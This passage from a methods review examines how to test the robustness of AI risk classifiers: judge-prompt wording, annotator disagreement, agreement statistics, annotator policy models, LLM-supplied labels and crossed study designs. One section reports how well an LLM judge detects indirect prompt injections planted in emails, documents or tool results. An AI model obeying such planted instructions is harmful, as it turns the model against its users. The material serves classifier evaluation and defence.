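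Researchers can build matched examples for an interpretable classifier by changing only what makes each harmful text harmful, then having annotators label both versions. Both versions should be on the same side of any split between training and test data. Besides the AUC, researchers should report how often the harmful text in a pair scores higher than its partner. Suppose a harmful chemistry text scores 5 and its partner 4, while a harmful cooking text scores 2 and its partner 1. The classifier ranks both pairs correctly, but the AUC is only 0.75 because the harmless chemistry text outranks the harmful cooking text. The classifier can recognise harm within each topic, but no single threshold separates harmful from harmless texts in both.

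### The wording of the classifier's own prompt

A classifier that relies on a language model has its own prompt. One example, described earlier, is the reworded extraction prompt in Lyu and colleagues' rule-based classifier, but most of the evidence concerns LLM judges. Fomin had Llama-3.1-8B classify the same 10,054 texts with each of four judging prompts. Some texts contained indirect injections (instructions planted in emails, documents or tool results), and the rest were benign.

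| Judging prompt | Injections detected | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Instruction that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Instruction with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the type of attack more than doubled detection and also reduced false alarms, so the judge became better at telling the two classes apart, not only by shifting its threshold. With the security-analyst prompt, the judge detected 93% of attacks but also flagged 91.1% of the benign emails from BIPIA, one of the three sources of injections. These emails are the benign texts that most resemble the attacks, and the judge hardly distinguished between the two. It also flagged 40.6% of ordinary instructions from OpenOrca.

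Fomin left out a fifth prompt, which asked the judge to reason before answering, because the judge's answers to adversarial texts always broke off before the verdict. A deployed system needs a rule for missing verdicts. The detection rate would have been 0% if they counted as safe and 100% if they counted as risky.

The four prompts differ in the information they give as well as in wording. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested wording alone by writing 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks and measuring how often any two of them led to the same label:

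agreement between two prompts = texts that receive the same label from both / all texts

One task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for. Depending on the prompt, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% with GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. The other task was to rate the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale. Liu concludes that wording matters less for rating claims because agreement varied less between pairs of prompts. But the prompts for rating claims did not agree more often. When only identical labels counted as agreement, pairs of prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of the claims, while GPT-4o mini's average agreement on the question task was 71%.

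Neither task involves risk, and both models are old. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) provides a stronger reason for doubt. It gave newer models detailed instructions, written for human annotators, for identifying promises or levels of strategic reasoning in messages from economics experiments. Formatting, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT 5.4's accuracy and only a marginal one on the smaller GPT 5.4-nano's. The two Qwen 3.5 models were somewhat sensitive to style, but no change helped or hurt consistently. The content of the instructions mattered more, especially for strategic reasoning. Kramár and colleagues also tried eight other judging prompts with Gemini models, and none brought a significant improvement.

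These results suggest that a capable model with full definitions is much less sensitive to wording than a small model with a one-line instruction. They may still overstate how robust risk classifiers are to wording, because Çelebi and Penczynski kept only messages on which two annotators agreed. This removes the borderline cases, where wording is most likely to matter. Two prompts can also be equally accurate while making different mistakes, so the labels of individual texts can change even when accuracy is stable.

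Agreement between prompts can also look high simply because risky texts are rare. If two prompts each flag 2% of texts and never flag the same one, they still agree on 96% of texts. Researchers should therefore also report how often the prompts agree on texts that at least one of them flags, which is 0% in this example.

When a language model marks the features for an interpretable classifier, the prompt's wording can affect each feature separately. Suppose a rewording has a 5% chance of changing each of ten yes/no features, independently of the others. The chance that at least one changes is about 40%, but the verdict changes only if the score crosses the threshold. Researchers can measure how often features and verdicts change by writing several equivalent versions of each feature question and applying the same weights to the answers. Features that change often and have large weights need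 clearer definitions first.

Another option is to take a majority vote over several prompts. In Liu's question task, agreement for GPT-4o mini rose to about 95% when comparing the majority votes of two random groups of ten prompts, at ten times the cost. Both groups were drawn from the same 20 prompts, so they share five on average, and one person wrote all 20. Votes over prompts from two independent teams would probably agree less. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the prompts share. For a readable classifier, it is better to vote on each feature than on the final verdict, because a person can still recompute the verdict from one list of features and weights.

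## Different annotators

If a classifier scores differently against two sets of labels for the same texts, the difference must come from the labels, since the classifier's predictions haven't changed. Part of the difference may be noise, because annotators get tired and make mistakes. But a new group of annotators may also have a different idea of what counts as risky, in which case the new score measures agreement with a different standard.

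### Mistakes, ambiguous instructions and values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement between annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task or make mistakes in doing it, for example by judging the user's request when the instructions ask about the model's response. They may read unclear instructions differently. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether an educational text may quote such language. Or they may understand the instructions but hold different values.

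Each source has different consequences for a claim that a classifier is robust. Random mistakes lower the measured accuracy of any reasonably good classifier. If the classifier is right with probability *a*, and a label is wrong with probability *e* regardless of whether the classifier is right,

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 86% against labels with 10% errors. A lower score against labels from careless annotators is therefore no evidence against the classifier, and cleaner labels would raise the score. But if a whole pool of annotators labels the wrong thing, the score measures performance on a different task, and researchers need new labels.

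When the instructions are ambiguous, the claim is incomplete until researchers choose a reading and relabel the affected cases. Relabelling won't make annotator pools agree if their values differ, so researchers then have to state whose judgement the classifier matches. These cases overlap because, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values.

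A readable classifier can express a difference in annotators' values as a difference in weights. The toy classifier from the first section passes a response that encourages a harmful act without naming the dangerous item or giving steps. If a pool of annotators considers this response harmful, raising the weight for encouragement from 2 to 5 would make the classifier flag it and leave the other four verdicts in the table unchanged.

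### Agreement beyond chance

Like agreement between prompts, agreement between annotators can look high just because risky texts are rare. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a set of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. Only 5% of the tweets were called hate speech by a majority of annotators, and only 1.3% by all of them. Annotators therefore disagreed about most of the tweets that might be hate speech.

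Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but at their actual rates. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people who labelled 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues marked 161 and 103 of them as harmful. At these rates, chance would produce 78% agreement. They would have agreed most if the first person had marked every pair that the second did, and even then agreement would be 94.5% and kappa only 0.75.

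Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators and allows for missing labels:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Neither measure shows why annotators disagree. A low score may reflect carelessness or a difference in values, and annotators who share a misunderstanding can score highly.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how often a classifier can agree with individual people. Suppose that 100%, 80%, 60%, 20% and 0% of raters call five texts unsafe. A classifier that matches every majority verdict flags the first three. It agrees with a randomly chosen rater 100%, 80%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, an average of 84%. With *p* for the share of raters who call a text unsafe,

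ceiling = average over texts of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*

Always choosing the majority label matches individual raters' labels 84% of the time on these texts. No classifier can do better, because any other label would match fewer raters. A classifier that scores 82% against individual raters is therefore close to the maximum.

Two random raters agree on these five texts only 77.6% of the time. The best classifier agrees with people more often than that because it always gives the most common answer, which individual raters sometimes don't. Agreement between raters is therefore not an upper limit on a classifier's agreement with them, and exceeding it doesn't show that the classifier assesses risk better than people do.

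Studies with few labels per text overestimate the highest accuracy a classifier can reach against individual raters' labels. If raters overall are evenly split between two labels for a text, the true ceiling for that text is 50%. But in a sample of three raters, at least two must agree, and the majority label's share averages 75%, so the ceiling appears to be 75%. With one label per text, it appears to be 100%.

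### What to score against

Researchers can compare a classifier's output with the majority label from all raters, the majority label from each pool of raters, individual raters' labels, or the share of raters who call a text unsafe. Suppose the raters of the five texts come from two pools of equal size.

| Text | Pool A: unsafe | Pool B: unsafe | All raters: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
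| 2 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The next table compares a classifier that flags texts 1 to 3 with one that flags only texts 1 and 2.

| Scored against | Flags texts 1–3 | Flags texts 1–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall majority | 100% | 80% |
| Pool A's majority | 100% | 80% |
| Pool B's majority | 80% | 100% |
| Random rater, all | 84% | 80% |
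| Random rater, pool A | 86% | 74% |
| Random rater, pool B | 82% | 86% |

The first classifier looks perfect when scored against the overall majority, and that score doesn't show that pool B would prefer the second. The highest possible score is 86% for either pool. The first classifier reaches it for pool A but scores 82% for pool B.

In this example, the pools rank the texts in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. Raising the first classifier's threshold would adapt it to pool B, and this would count as recalibrated transfer. If pool B considered text 4 worse than text 3, no threshold would match its majority verdicts on both texts. Researchers would have to refit the weights or add a feature.

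Scoring the classifier against each rater separately shows who disagrees with it. With ten raters judging five texts each, an average agreement of 84% means eight disagreements in 50 judgements. Eight raters might disagree once each, which could easily be noise. Or two raters might disagree on three texts each and two others on one each, in which case the classifier scores only 40% against the first two. When the same people keep disagreeing, they may be following a different policy.

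A classifier that estimates the share of raters can be perfectly accurate even on contested texts. Here it would output 100%, 80%, 60%, 20% and 0%. Gordon and colleagues object that an operator must still decide whether to block each text, and even the best decisions would contradict 16% of the raters' judgements. Estimated shares are more useful if the operator can send contested cases to a human reviewer.

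### Disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues tried to separate annotators' inconsistency from stable differences of opinion. They define an annotator's primary label as the label they would give most often if asked about the same text many times. They estimated how often labels depart from the primary one using datasets with repeated questions. For datasets without repeats, they approximated this from patterns in the whole table of labels. They then compared the classifier's prediction for each text with every annotator's estimated primary label instead of with one aggregated label.

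A simplified version shows how the correction works. Suppose people change their answer to 10% of repeated questions. If each answer departs from the primary label with probability *f*, two answers differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), so *f* is about 5.3%. When a share *q* of labels is "unsafe", the corrected share is

(*q* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*)

with results below 0% or above 100% set to those limits. In the five-text example, 80% becomes 84%, 60% becomes 61% and 20% becomes 16%, and the ceiling rises from 84% to 86%. Inconsistency would then explain only a small part of the disagreement. The method doesn't remove consistent mistakes. If someone always judges the user's request instead of the response, the mistaken label is that person's primary label.

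The best-known result is for detecting toxic comments, where models had a reported AUC of 0.95. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that matches every aggregated label, would score only 0.73 against primary labels. The 0.73 is the oracle's score and not a real model's, although the paper's abstract describes the result as correcting performance from 0.95 to 0.73. If the oracle gives only yes/no verdicts, a classifier that ranks texts could score higher. In the five-text example, before any correction, the majority's yes/no verdicts have an AUC of 0.84, while ranking the texts by the share of raters gives 0.92. The result is still a strong warning about aggregated labels, especially since the same correction made little difference on tasks such as recognising objects.

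### Annotator Policy Models

Oesterling and colleagues go further and try to describe what each annotator objects to. Their Annotator Policy Model is a concept model trained to predict the labels given by one person or one language model. Its weights or rules are meant to approximate the policy behind those labels without asking annotators for explanations, which can be unreliable.

The team built the vocabulary by having GPT-4o list safety-relevant words and phrases in texts from BeaverTails. They merged near-duplicates, grouped similar terms and had GPT-4o name each group, which left 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition". An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, then marked about ten concepts as present in each text.

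One version of the policy model is a logistic regression with no negative weights:

score = *b* + sum of (*wⱼ* × *xⱼ*), with every *wⱼ* ≥ 0

Each *xⱼ* is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not. Concepts can only raise the score, so a text counts as safe until enough alarming concepts appear. The other version is a list of rules joined by "or", and each rule names one or more concepts that must all be present. In GPT-4o's rules for BeaverTails, for example, weaponry is enough to make a text unsafe, while "substances" is enough when combined with "drug consumption methods" but not by itself.

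A refusal can't offset an alarming word in either version. The vocabulary needs a concept such as "model complies" to separate refusals from compliance. It also includes "harm", "danger" and "offensive content", although Oesterling and colleagues wanted concepts to record facts and leave the judgement to the policy model. "Offensive content" has the largest weight in GPT-4o's model for a second dataset, WildGuardMix. A reader who learns that an annotator objects to offensive content still doesn't know what that annotator finds offensive.

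The first tests used labels from five language models, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2 7B. On the BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the labels. If each model labelled half the texts unsafe, kappa would be 0.6 to 0.8. The labelling prompt did not define "safe" or "unsafe", so a full guideline might have reduced the disagreement considerably.

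To check whether the method can recover a known policy, the team instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As expected, the policy model for the first run relied on drug concepts and the one for the second relied on weapon concepts. These two policies differ much more than those of most real annotators, so this was an easy test.

### What carried over to a second dataset

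Oesterling and colleagues also applied the vocabulary from BeaverTails to WildGuardMix and report minimal loss of performance. The table gives the accuracy of the regression and the share of unsafe texts that the rules caught.

| Source of labels | Accuracy, BeaverTails | Accuracy, WildGuardMix | Unsafe caught, BeaverTails | Unsafe caught, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 0.90 | 0.76 | 88% | 62% |
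| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.74 | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.74 | 78% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 72% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 47% | 54% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 53% | 48% |

"Minimal" is a fair description for some of the language models, and accuracy rose for two of them. It doesn't fit the original labels, on which accuracy fell by 14 points and the rules missed 38% of unsafe texts, up from 12%. The regression meets the abstract's claim of more than 80% accuracy on language models' labels for three of the five models on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix.

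The weights also differed between the datasets. In GPT-4o's model for BeaverTails, the largest were 1.33 for "weaponry" and 1.19 for "substances". On WildGuardMix, they were 1.39 for "offensive content" and 0.89 for "manipulation". The team trained a new policy model for each dataset, so this was refit transfer. The vocabulary carried over, but the experiment doesn't test whether a policy learned on one dataset predicts the same annotator's labels on another. A model with frozen BeaverTails weights would probably do badly on WildGuardMix, because the BeaverTails texts covered only drugs and weapons and could not have taught it much about, say, sexual exploitation.

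The comparison doesn't test transfer between annotators either. One could test this by scoring GPT-4o's policy model, unchanged, against Qwen's labels for texts that were not in training. The difference between that score and the model's score against GPT-4o's labels for the same texts would show how much the change of annotator matters.

### The counterfactual test

A policy model could predict an annotator's labels from concepts that merely correlate with what the annotator considers unsafe. To check for this, Oesterling and colleagues took texts that an annotator had labeled unsafe and identified the concepts behind the policy model's verdict. They then had GPT-4o remove or alter those concepts while changing each text as little as possible. If the annotator then changed its verdict, that suggested the concepts mattered to its decision.

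The policy model and the language-model annotator gave the same verdict on most of the edited texts. The rules matched the GPT annotators better, and the regression matched the Qwen annotators better. The paper concludes that the concepts cause the annotators' verdicts rather than only correlating with them.

The test doesn't show that the policy model captured what is distinctive about one annotator, because many edits replaced a dangerous item with a harmless one or made instructions vaguer, which would persuade almost any annotator that the text had become safe. Better controls would be edits guided by another annotator's policy model, or edits that remove concepts with zero weight. Some edits only added a disclaimer that the text was fictional, so the disclaimer itself might have changed the verdict. The team also edited only unsafe texts. Adding a concept to a safe text and checking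 whether the annotator then objects would test the opposite direction.

### DICES

The tests with human annotators used DICES, a set of 350 conversations between users and a language model. Each conversation has labels from 123 raters, or 43,050 labels in all, and a reference label from safety experts. The raters were supposed to judge only the model's responses. Oesterling and colleagues built a new vocabulary of concepts for the behaviour of the user and the model, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They then fitted rules to each rater's labels and looked for any that were missing from a model of the expert labels.

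Some raters' rules flagged conversations because the user behaved harmfully, even when the model responded safely. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Still others objected to follow-up questions, which can keep a harmful conversation going. The paper classifies the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as ambiguity in the policy.

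This classification is the researchers' judgment and isn't part of the rules. A rater who flags a friendly reply to a hateful user may have overlooked the instruction, or may believe that a friendly reply is itself unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why. Asking a few raters about the conversations that their unusual rules flag would help to determine the reasons.

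They also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the model eventually changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A majority vote of all raters can hide such differences. They suggest adding the rules found only in under-represented groups to the majority's rules. The added rules can only flag more texts, so they would catch more of what these groups object to but also raise more false alarms by the majority's standard.

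To check that the differences between groups were real, the team took the conversations that only one group called unsafe and counted how many were covered by rules found only in that group's model. The calculation apparently includes the conversations used to fit the rules. With only 350 conversations, a rule that combines three or four concepts can fit one or two conversations by chance. Randomly reassigning raters to groups and repeating the analysis would show how many distinctive rules appear when the groups don't differ. Testing the rules on new conversations would show whether they describe a lasting policy.

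### Raters from the groups a text targets

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared toxicity ratings from people who belong to the group mentioned in a post (the in-group) with ratings from people who don't (the out-group). The researchers took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups and added versions that place the posts in invented conversations, giving 6,822 in total. Three in-group and three out-group raters in the United States scored each one from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

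In-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. On posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, the out-group more often saw harm where the in-group didn't. On posts about Asian people, the out-group more often missed harm that the in-group saw. A single threshold change would therefore not adapt a classifier from out-group to in-group labels.

Much of the 27.5% may be ordinary disagreement. If two sets of three raters came from the same population, their majority verdicts would differ 17% of the time on the five texts in the earlier example. The raters in *ModelCitizens* agreed less than the raters in that example, with alphas from 0.30 to 0.47 compared with about 0.55. If the shares of raters who call a post toxic follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, these alphas imply disagreement on about 18% to 26% of posts even with no difference between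 the groups. This estimate is rough, partly because group differences may themselves have lowered the alphas. The direction of the disagreements and a statistical test of the scores provide better evidence of real differences.

Suvarna and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on in-group labels, out-group labels or both combined, and tested each version against in-group labels. Accuracy was 75.2% with in-group training, 74.9% with combined training and 72.3% with out-group training. Of the 669 test posts, the in-group version matched the in-group labels on only two more than the combined version and 19 more than the out-group version. The 19-post difference could still be partly chance. The paper gives no scores against out-group labels, so we can't tell whether training on one side's labels makes a model worse for the other. The classifier is also opaque, so nobody can read from it which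 posts or words account for the difference.

In an older experiment, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) also had several pools label the same texts: African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who identified as neither. They found statistically significant differences in how the pools labelled comments about identity. To join a pool, raters had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly. The team left out ambiguous examples about the identity groups so that the screening would not impose an answer on the cases of interest.

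### Instructions change people's labels too

Changing the instructions can change the labels even when the annotators come from the same population. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025), annotators rated how offensive texts were or which emotion they expressed. Each person saw one of ten versions of the instructions, and ten people labelled each text under each version. The offensiveness labels changed significantly when the team reversed the order of the options, changed their number or intensity, added definitions or asked for a confidence score. The emotion labels changed when the team replaced the options with synonyms, introduced typos into them or told people to be careful.

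Changing the instructions usually had small effects. For people, the difference from the original instructions averaged 0.32 and varied little between versions. Even a trivial change, such as adding the word "or" before the last option, produced a difference of about 0.31, so most of the 0.32 must come from having only ten people per text. Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms produced a larger difference, 0.44. For the five old language models, the average was lower, at 0.22, but the difference varied much more from one change to another.

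Li, Papay and Klinger treated every label as independent in their significance tests, although each person labelled about 20 texts. One unusually strict person could therefore shift many labels at once, so the tests may overstate the certainty of some effects. Two pools of annotators also can't be compared fairly if one answers a yes/no question and the other uses a five-point scale. A study that changes the annotators should keep the definitions and response options the same, or test the new instructions separately.

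### When a language model can supply the labels

Many of the experiments in earlier sections used an LLM judge for reference labels because human labels are expensive. The judge's errors can make a classifier seem to perform differently in two settings when it doesn't. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on outputs from two source models, and 100 of 1,000 outputs from each are harmful. The judge labels the first model's outputs perfectly but calls 45 of the second model's safe outputs harmful. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier flags about 92 of the 145 outputs labeled harmful, and its sensitivity on the second model appears to be 0.64. If the classifier wrongly flags the same 45 outputs, its apparent sensitivity is 0.93. Shared mistakes are a particular concern when one language model supplies both the reference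 labels and the features for a readable classifier.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some model configurations classifying ideology or framing. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a lower rate.

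By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. A transfer study should therefore fix the labelling model and prompt before looking at the classifier's results. The human labels count as the truth in all these figures, although another pool of human annotators might also have reached different conclusions.

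Human labels prevent false positives better than they prevent missed effects. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no machine labels, about 10% of the hypotheses with no true effect appeared significant, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A study that finds no loss of accuracy after such a correction may therefore have been unable to detect a loss.

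*The Alternative Annotator Test* offers a way to decide whether a model can replace people on a particular task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn:

1. Set one annotator aside and use the others' labels as the standard.
2. For each text, record whether the annotator or the model comes closer to that standard, with ties allowed.
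3. Test whether the annotator's average advantage is below a margin ε, chosen to reflect how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat for every annotator. The model passes if it wins at least half of these tests.

With *d* for the annotator's average advantage, *s* for its standard deviation and *n* texts, the test statistic is

*t* = (*d* − ε)/(*s*/√*n*)

Suppose that on 100 texts the annotator is closer on 11, the model is closer on nine, and they tie on the rest. The annotator's advantage is 0.02. At the usual 5% level, the model wins with a margin of 0.10 (*t* = −1.78) but not with a margin of 0.05 (*t* = −0.67). Researchers should therefore set and justify the margin in advance.

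This test needs the same annotators to label every text, which is uncommon in large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws texts and several human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the labels falls by more than a set margin. In experiments with 18 language models and 20 datasets, the models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

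Passing either test shows that a model fits in with one pool of annotators on one set of texts. It may still fail with another pool, or on outputs from a new source model. A model can also pass the original test while losing to nearly half of the annotators, who may be the ones with a minority view. A transfer study should therefore repeat the test in each setting where it will use machine labels.

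*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to assess the risks of three AI systems from the viewpoints of people such as surgeons, patients and fraud analysts. The simulated groups disagreed about 21% to 66% of the risks, depending on the system. The study had no human raters, so its results can suggest questions to ask real surgeons and patients but can't predict how they would label the risks.

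### One expert standard or a result for each group

Some researchers would settle disagreements by having experts set one standard. The case for this is strongest on factual questions that most raters may not be able to answer, such as whether a set of instructions would actually cause harm. An operator also needs a single decision for each text, and a fixed standard makes studies comparable. In DICES, some raters apparently judged the user instead of the model, which is a reason to at least use trained annotators.

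But experts disagree too. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which the moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts. Even the two clinicians who worked with Lyu and colleagues found "harm to self" unclear. Expertise doesn't remove bias either. Goyal and colleagues describe a classifier trained on experts' labels that flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as those associated with White users.

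Separate results for each annotator group can show where a classifier fails the people most affected, which an average can hide. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that trying to minimise disagreement oversimplifies it, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the data or the context. But small groups give uncertain estimates, and with many groups some differences will appear by chance. Suvarna and colleagues caution that a group's average doesn't capture the range of views within it. An operator also still has to decide which group to follow when groups conflict.

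For questions of fact, researchers can best test a robustness claim against experts who follow a written guideline. At least two experts should label each text independently so that their disagreement is visible. For questions such as whether a joke is degrading, expertise gives much less reason to prefer one group's answer, so researchers should choose the main standard before the test and also report sensitivity, the false positive rate and the accuracy ceiling for each group. If a classifier is 82% accurate against individual raters in both of two groups, but the ceilings are 84% and 95%, it works much less well for the second group.

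## Varying models, styles and annotators in one study

A study that changes one factor at a time starts from a single combination, such as one source model answering direct requests, then tests the other models with that style and the other styles with that model. With 8 models and 4 styles, this covers 11 of the 32 possible combinations. To predict the other 21, researchers must assume that each style changes accuracy by the same amount for every model. If it doesn't, model and style interact, and only a study that includes the missing combinations can detect this.

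A crossed design combines every model with every style. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used one to test six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and may call it several times for one task. The study measured model safety rather than classifier accuracy, but the statistical problem is the same. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the answers. On a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 for Llama 4. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other, and averaging the two changes gives an increase of only one point.

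Crossing the factors also makes better use of the labels. If researchers spread 800 responses over the 11 combinations, they compare two styles using about 73 responses each, all from one model. If they spread the same 800 responses over all 32 combinations, they have 200 responses for each style, drawn from eight models.

### A crossed study with 800 responses

Suppose researchers write 25 base prompts, word each one in 4 styles and send every version to 8 models. They get 800 responses. With 5 labels for each response, they need 4,000 labels, or 100 from each of 40 annotators.

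The simplest way to divide the work is to assign five annotators to each model, since each model wrote exactly 100 responses. This would ruin the study. If the five annotators for one model happened to be strict, that model would appear to write more harmful responses, and nobody could tell its behaviour apart from their strictness. Every annotator should label responses from every model in every style. One way to arrange this is:

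1. Take one base prompt in one style, which gives eight responses, one from each model.
2. Divide the 40 annotators at random into eight groups of five, and give each group one of the responses.
3. Do the same for the other 99 combinations of prompt and style, with new groups each time, and rotate the models so that each annotator gets a similar number of responses from each.

Each annotator then labels 25 responses in each style and 12 or 13 from each model. Changing the groups lets researchers compare any annotator with many others on the same responses. Annotators see each base prompt four times, so it helps to spread the repeats over several sessions. They should not know which model wrote a response.

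If the study also compares annotator pools, five pools of eight people fit this plan exactly. In each round, the eight members of a pool label one response each, so every response gets one label from every pool. With two pools, five labels per response don't divide evenly, so four or six would be better.

This study is large enough to estimate how much accuracy varies between combinations, but not to measure accuracy precisely in any one of them. Each combination has only 25 responses, so if the classifier is right on 86% of them, the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

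### When some models rarely produce risky outputs

The plan collects the same number of responses from every model, but some models will produce fewer risky ones than others. At the rates Mishra and colleagues observed, 100 responses would include one or two harmful ones from the safest model and about six from the least safe, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity. To get 50 harmful responses from each, researchers would need about 3,300 responses from the safest model and 800 from the least safe.

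Researchers don't have to label every unflagged response, since they can label a weighted random sample of them, as described earlier. They should flag responses with several classifiers, because any single one may miss the same cases as the classifier under test.

Researchers can also choose base prompts that draw more harmful answers. They should use models outside the study to choose them, or the selection will be biased towards the models used. The results then apply to prompts of that kind and not to ordinary use. Dropping the safest models is a worse solution because it limits the claim to less safe models. If a model still produces too few risky responses, researchers can report the classifier's false positive rate on that model and state that its sensitivity is unknown. They should set the minimum number of risky responses in advance, so that they can't exclude a model because of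 its result.

Unequal numbers of risky responses per model also affect the average. Suppose a classifier catches 190 of 200 risky responses from one model, 40 of 50 from another and 6 of 10 from a third. Pooling the responses gives a sensitivity of 0.91, while averaging the three models' results gives 0.78. The pooled figure mostly reflects the first model, while the average gives each model equal weight and so depends heavily on the ten responses from the third.

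### Dividing the variation into components

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in a measurement comes from each factor. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, describe its two stages. A generalizability study estimates these variance components from existing data. A decision study then uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with more raters. Song and colleagues applied the method to essays by 30 learners of Chinese, scored by two people and seven language models. The human raters were more consistent overall than the models, and combining the two sets of scores improved reliability.

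For a risk classifier, let *Y* be 1 if the verdict matches an annotator's label and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers can then fit a mixed-effects model:

*Y* = overall mean + model + style + annotator + item + model × style + model × annotator + style × annotator + remainder

The first four terms after the mean are main effects. The term for a source model is the classifier's accuracy on that model's outputs, averaged over styles and annotators, minus the overall mean. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. For example, a negative model × style term means that accuracy for that combination is lower than expected from the two main effects. To study sensitivity, researchers use only the "risky" labels.

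"Mixed" means the researchers treat some factors as random and others as fixed. The tested levels of a random factor stand for a larger population, and the researchers estimate how much that population varies. Results for a fixed factor apply only to the levels tested. Prompt style is a fixed factor if a company uses exactly four templates. If users can write however they like, the four styles tested are a sample, so style is a random factor and the researchers have to allow for styles they didn't test.

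The same choice arises for the items. *New Report*, a summary of work by the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include uncertainty from the choice of questions. The full publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses generalized linear mixed models, which suit right-or-wrong results better than the equation above, since that equation can predict an accuracy above 100%.

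If *M*, *S*, *A* and *N* are the numbers of models, styles, annotators and items, and each *V* is a variance component, then in a balanced study

variance of the average = *V*ₘ/*M* + *V*ₛ/*S* + *V*ₐ/*A* + *V*ᵢ/*N* + *V*ₘₛ/(*MS*) + *V*ₘₐ/(*MA*) + *V*ₛₐ/(*SA*)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. For simplicity, *V*ᵢ includes the remainder. Each term shrinks only when researchers add levels of its own factor, so adding items reduces only one of the seven.

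A study can't estimate a component for a factor it never varies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about studies with one LLM judge and one wording of its instructions. The judge's errors mix with the differences between responses, and no later calculation can separate them. Likewise, a study with one source model can't estimate *V*ₘ. Leaving that term out of the formula amounts to assuming that all models are alike.

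### How many models, styles, annotators and items

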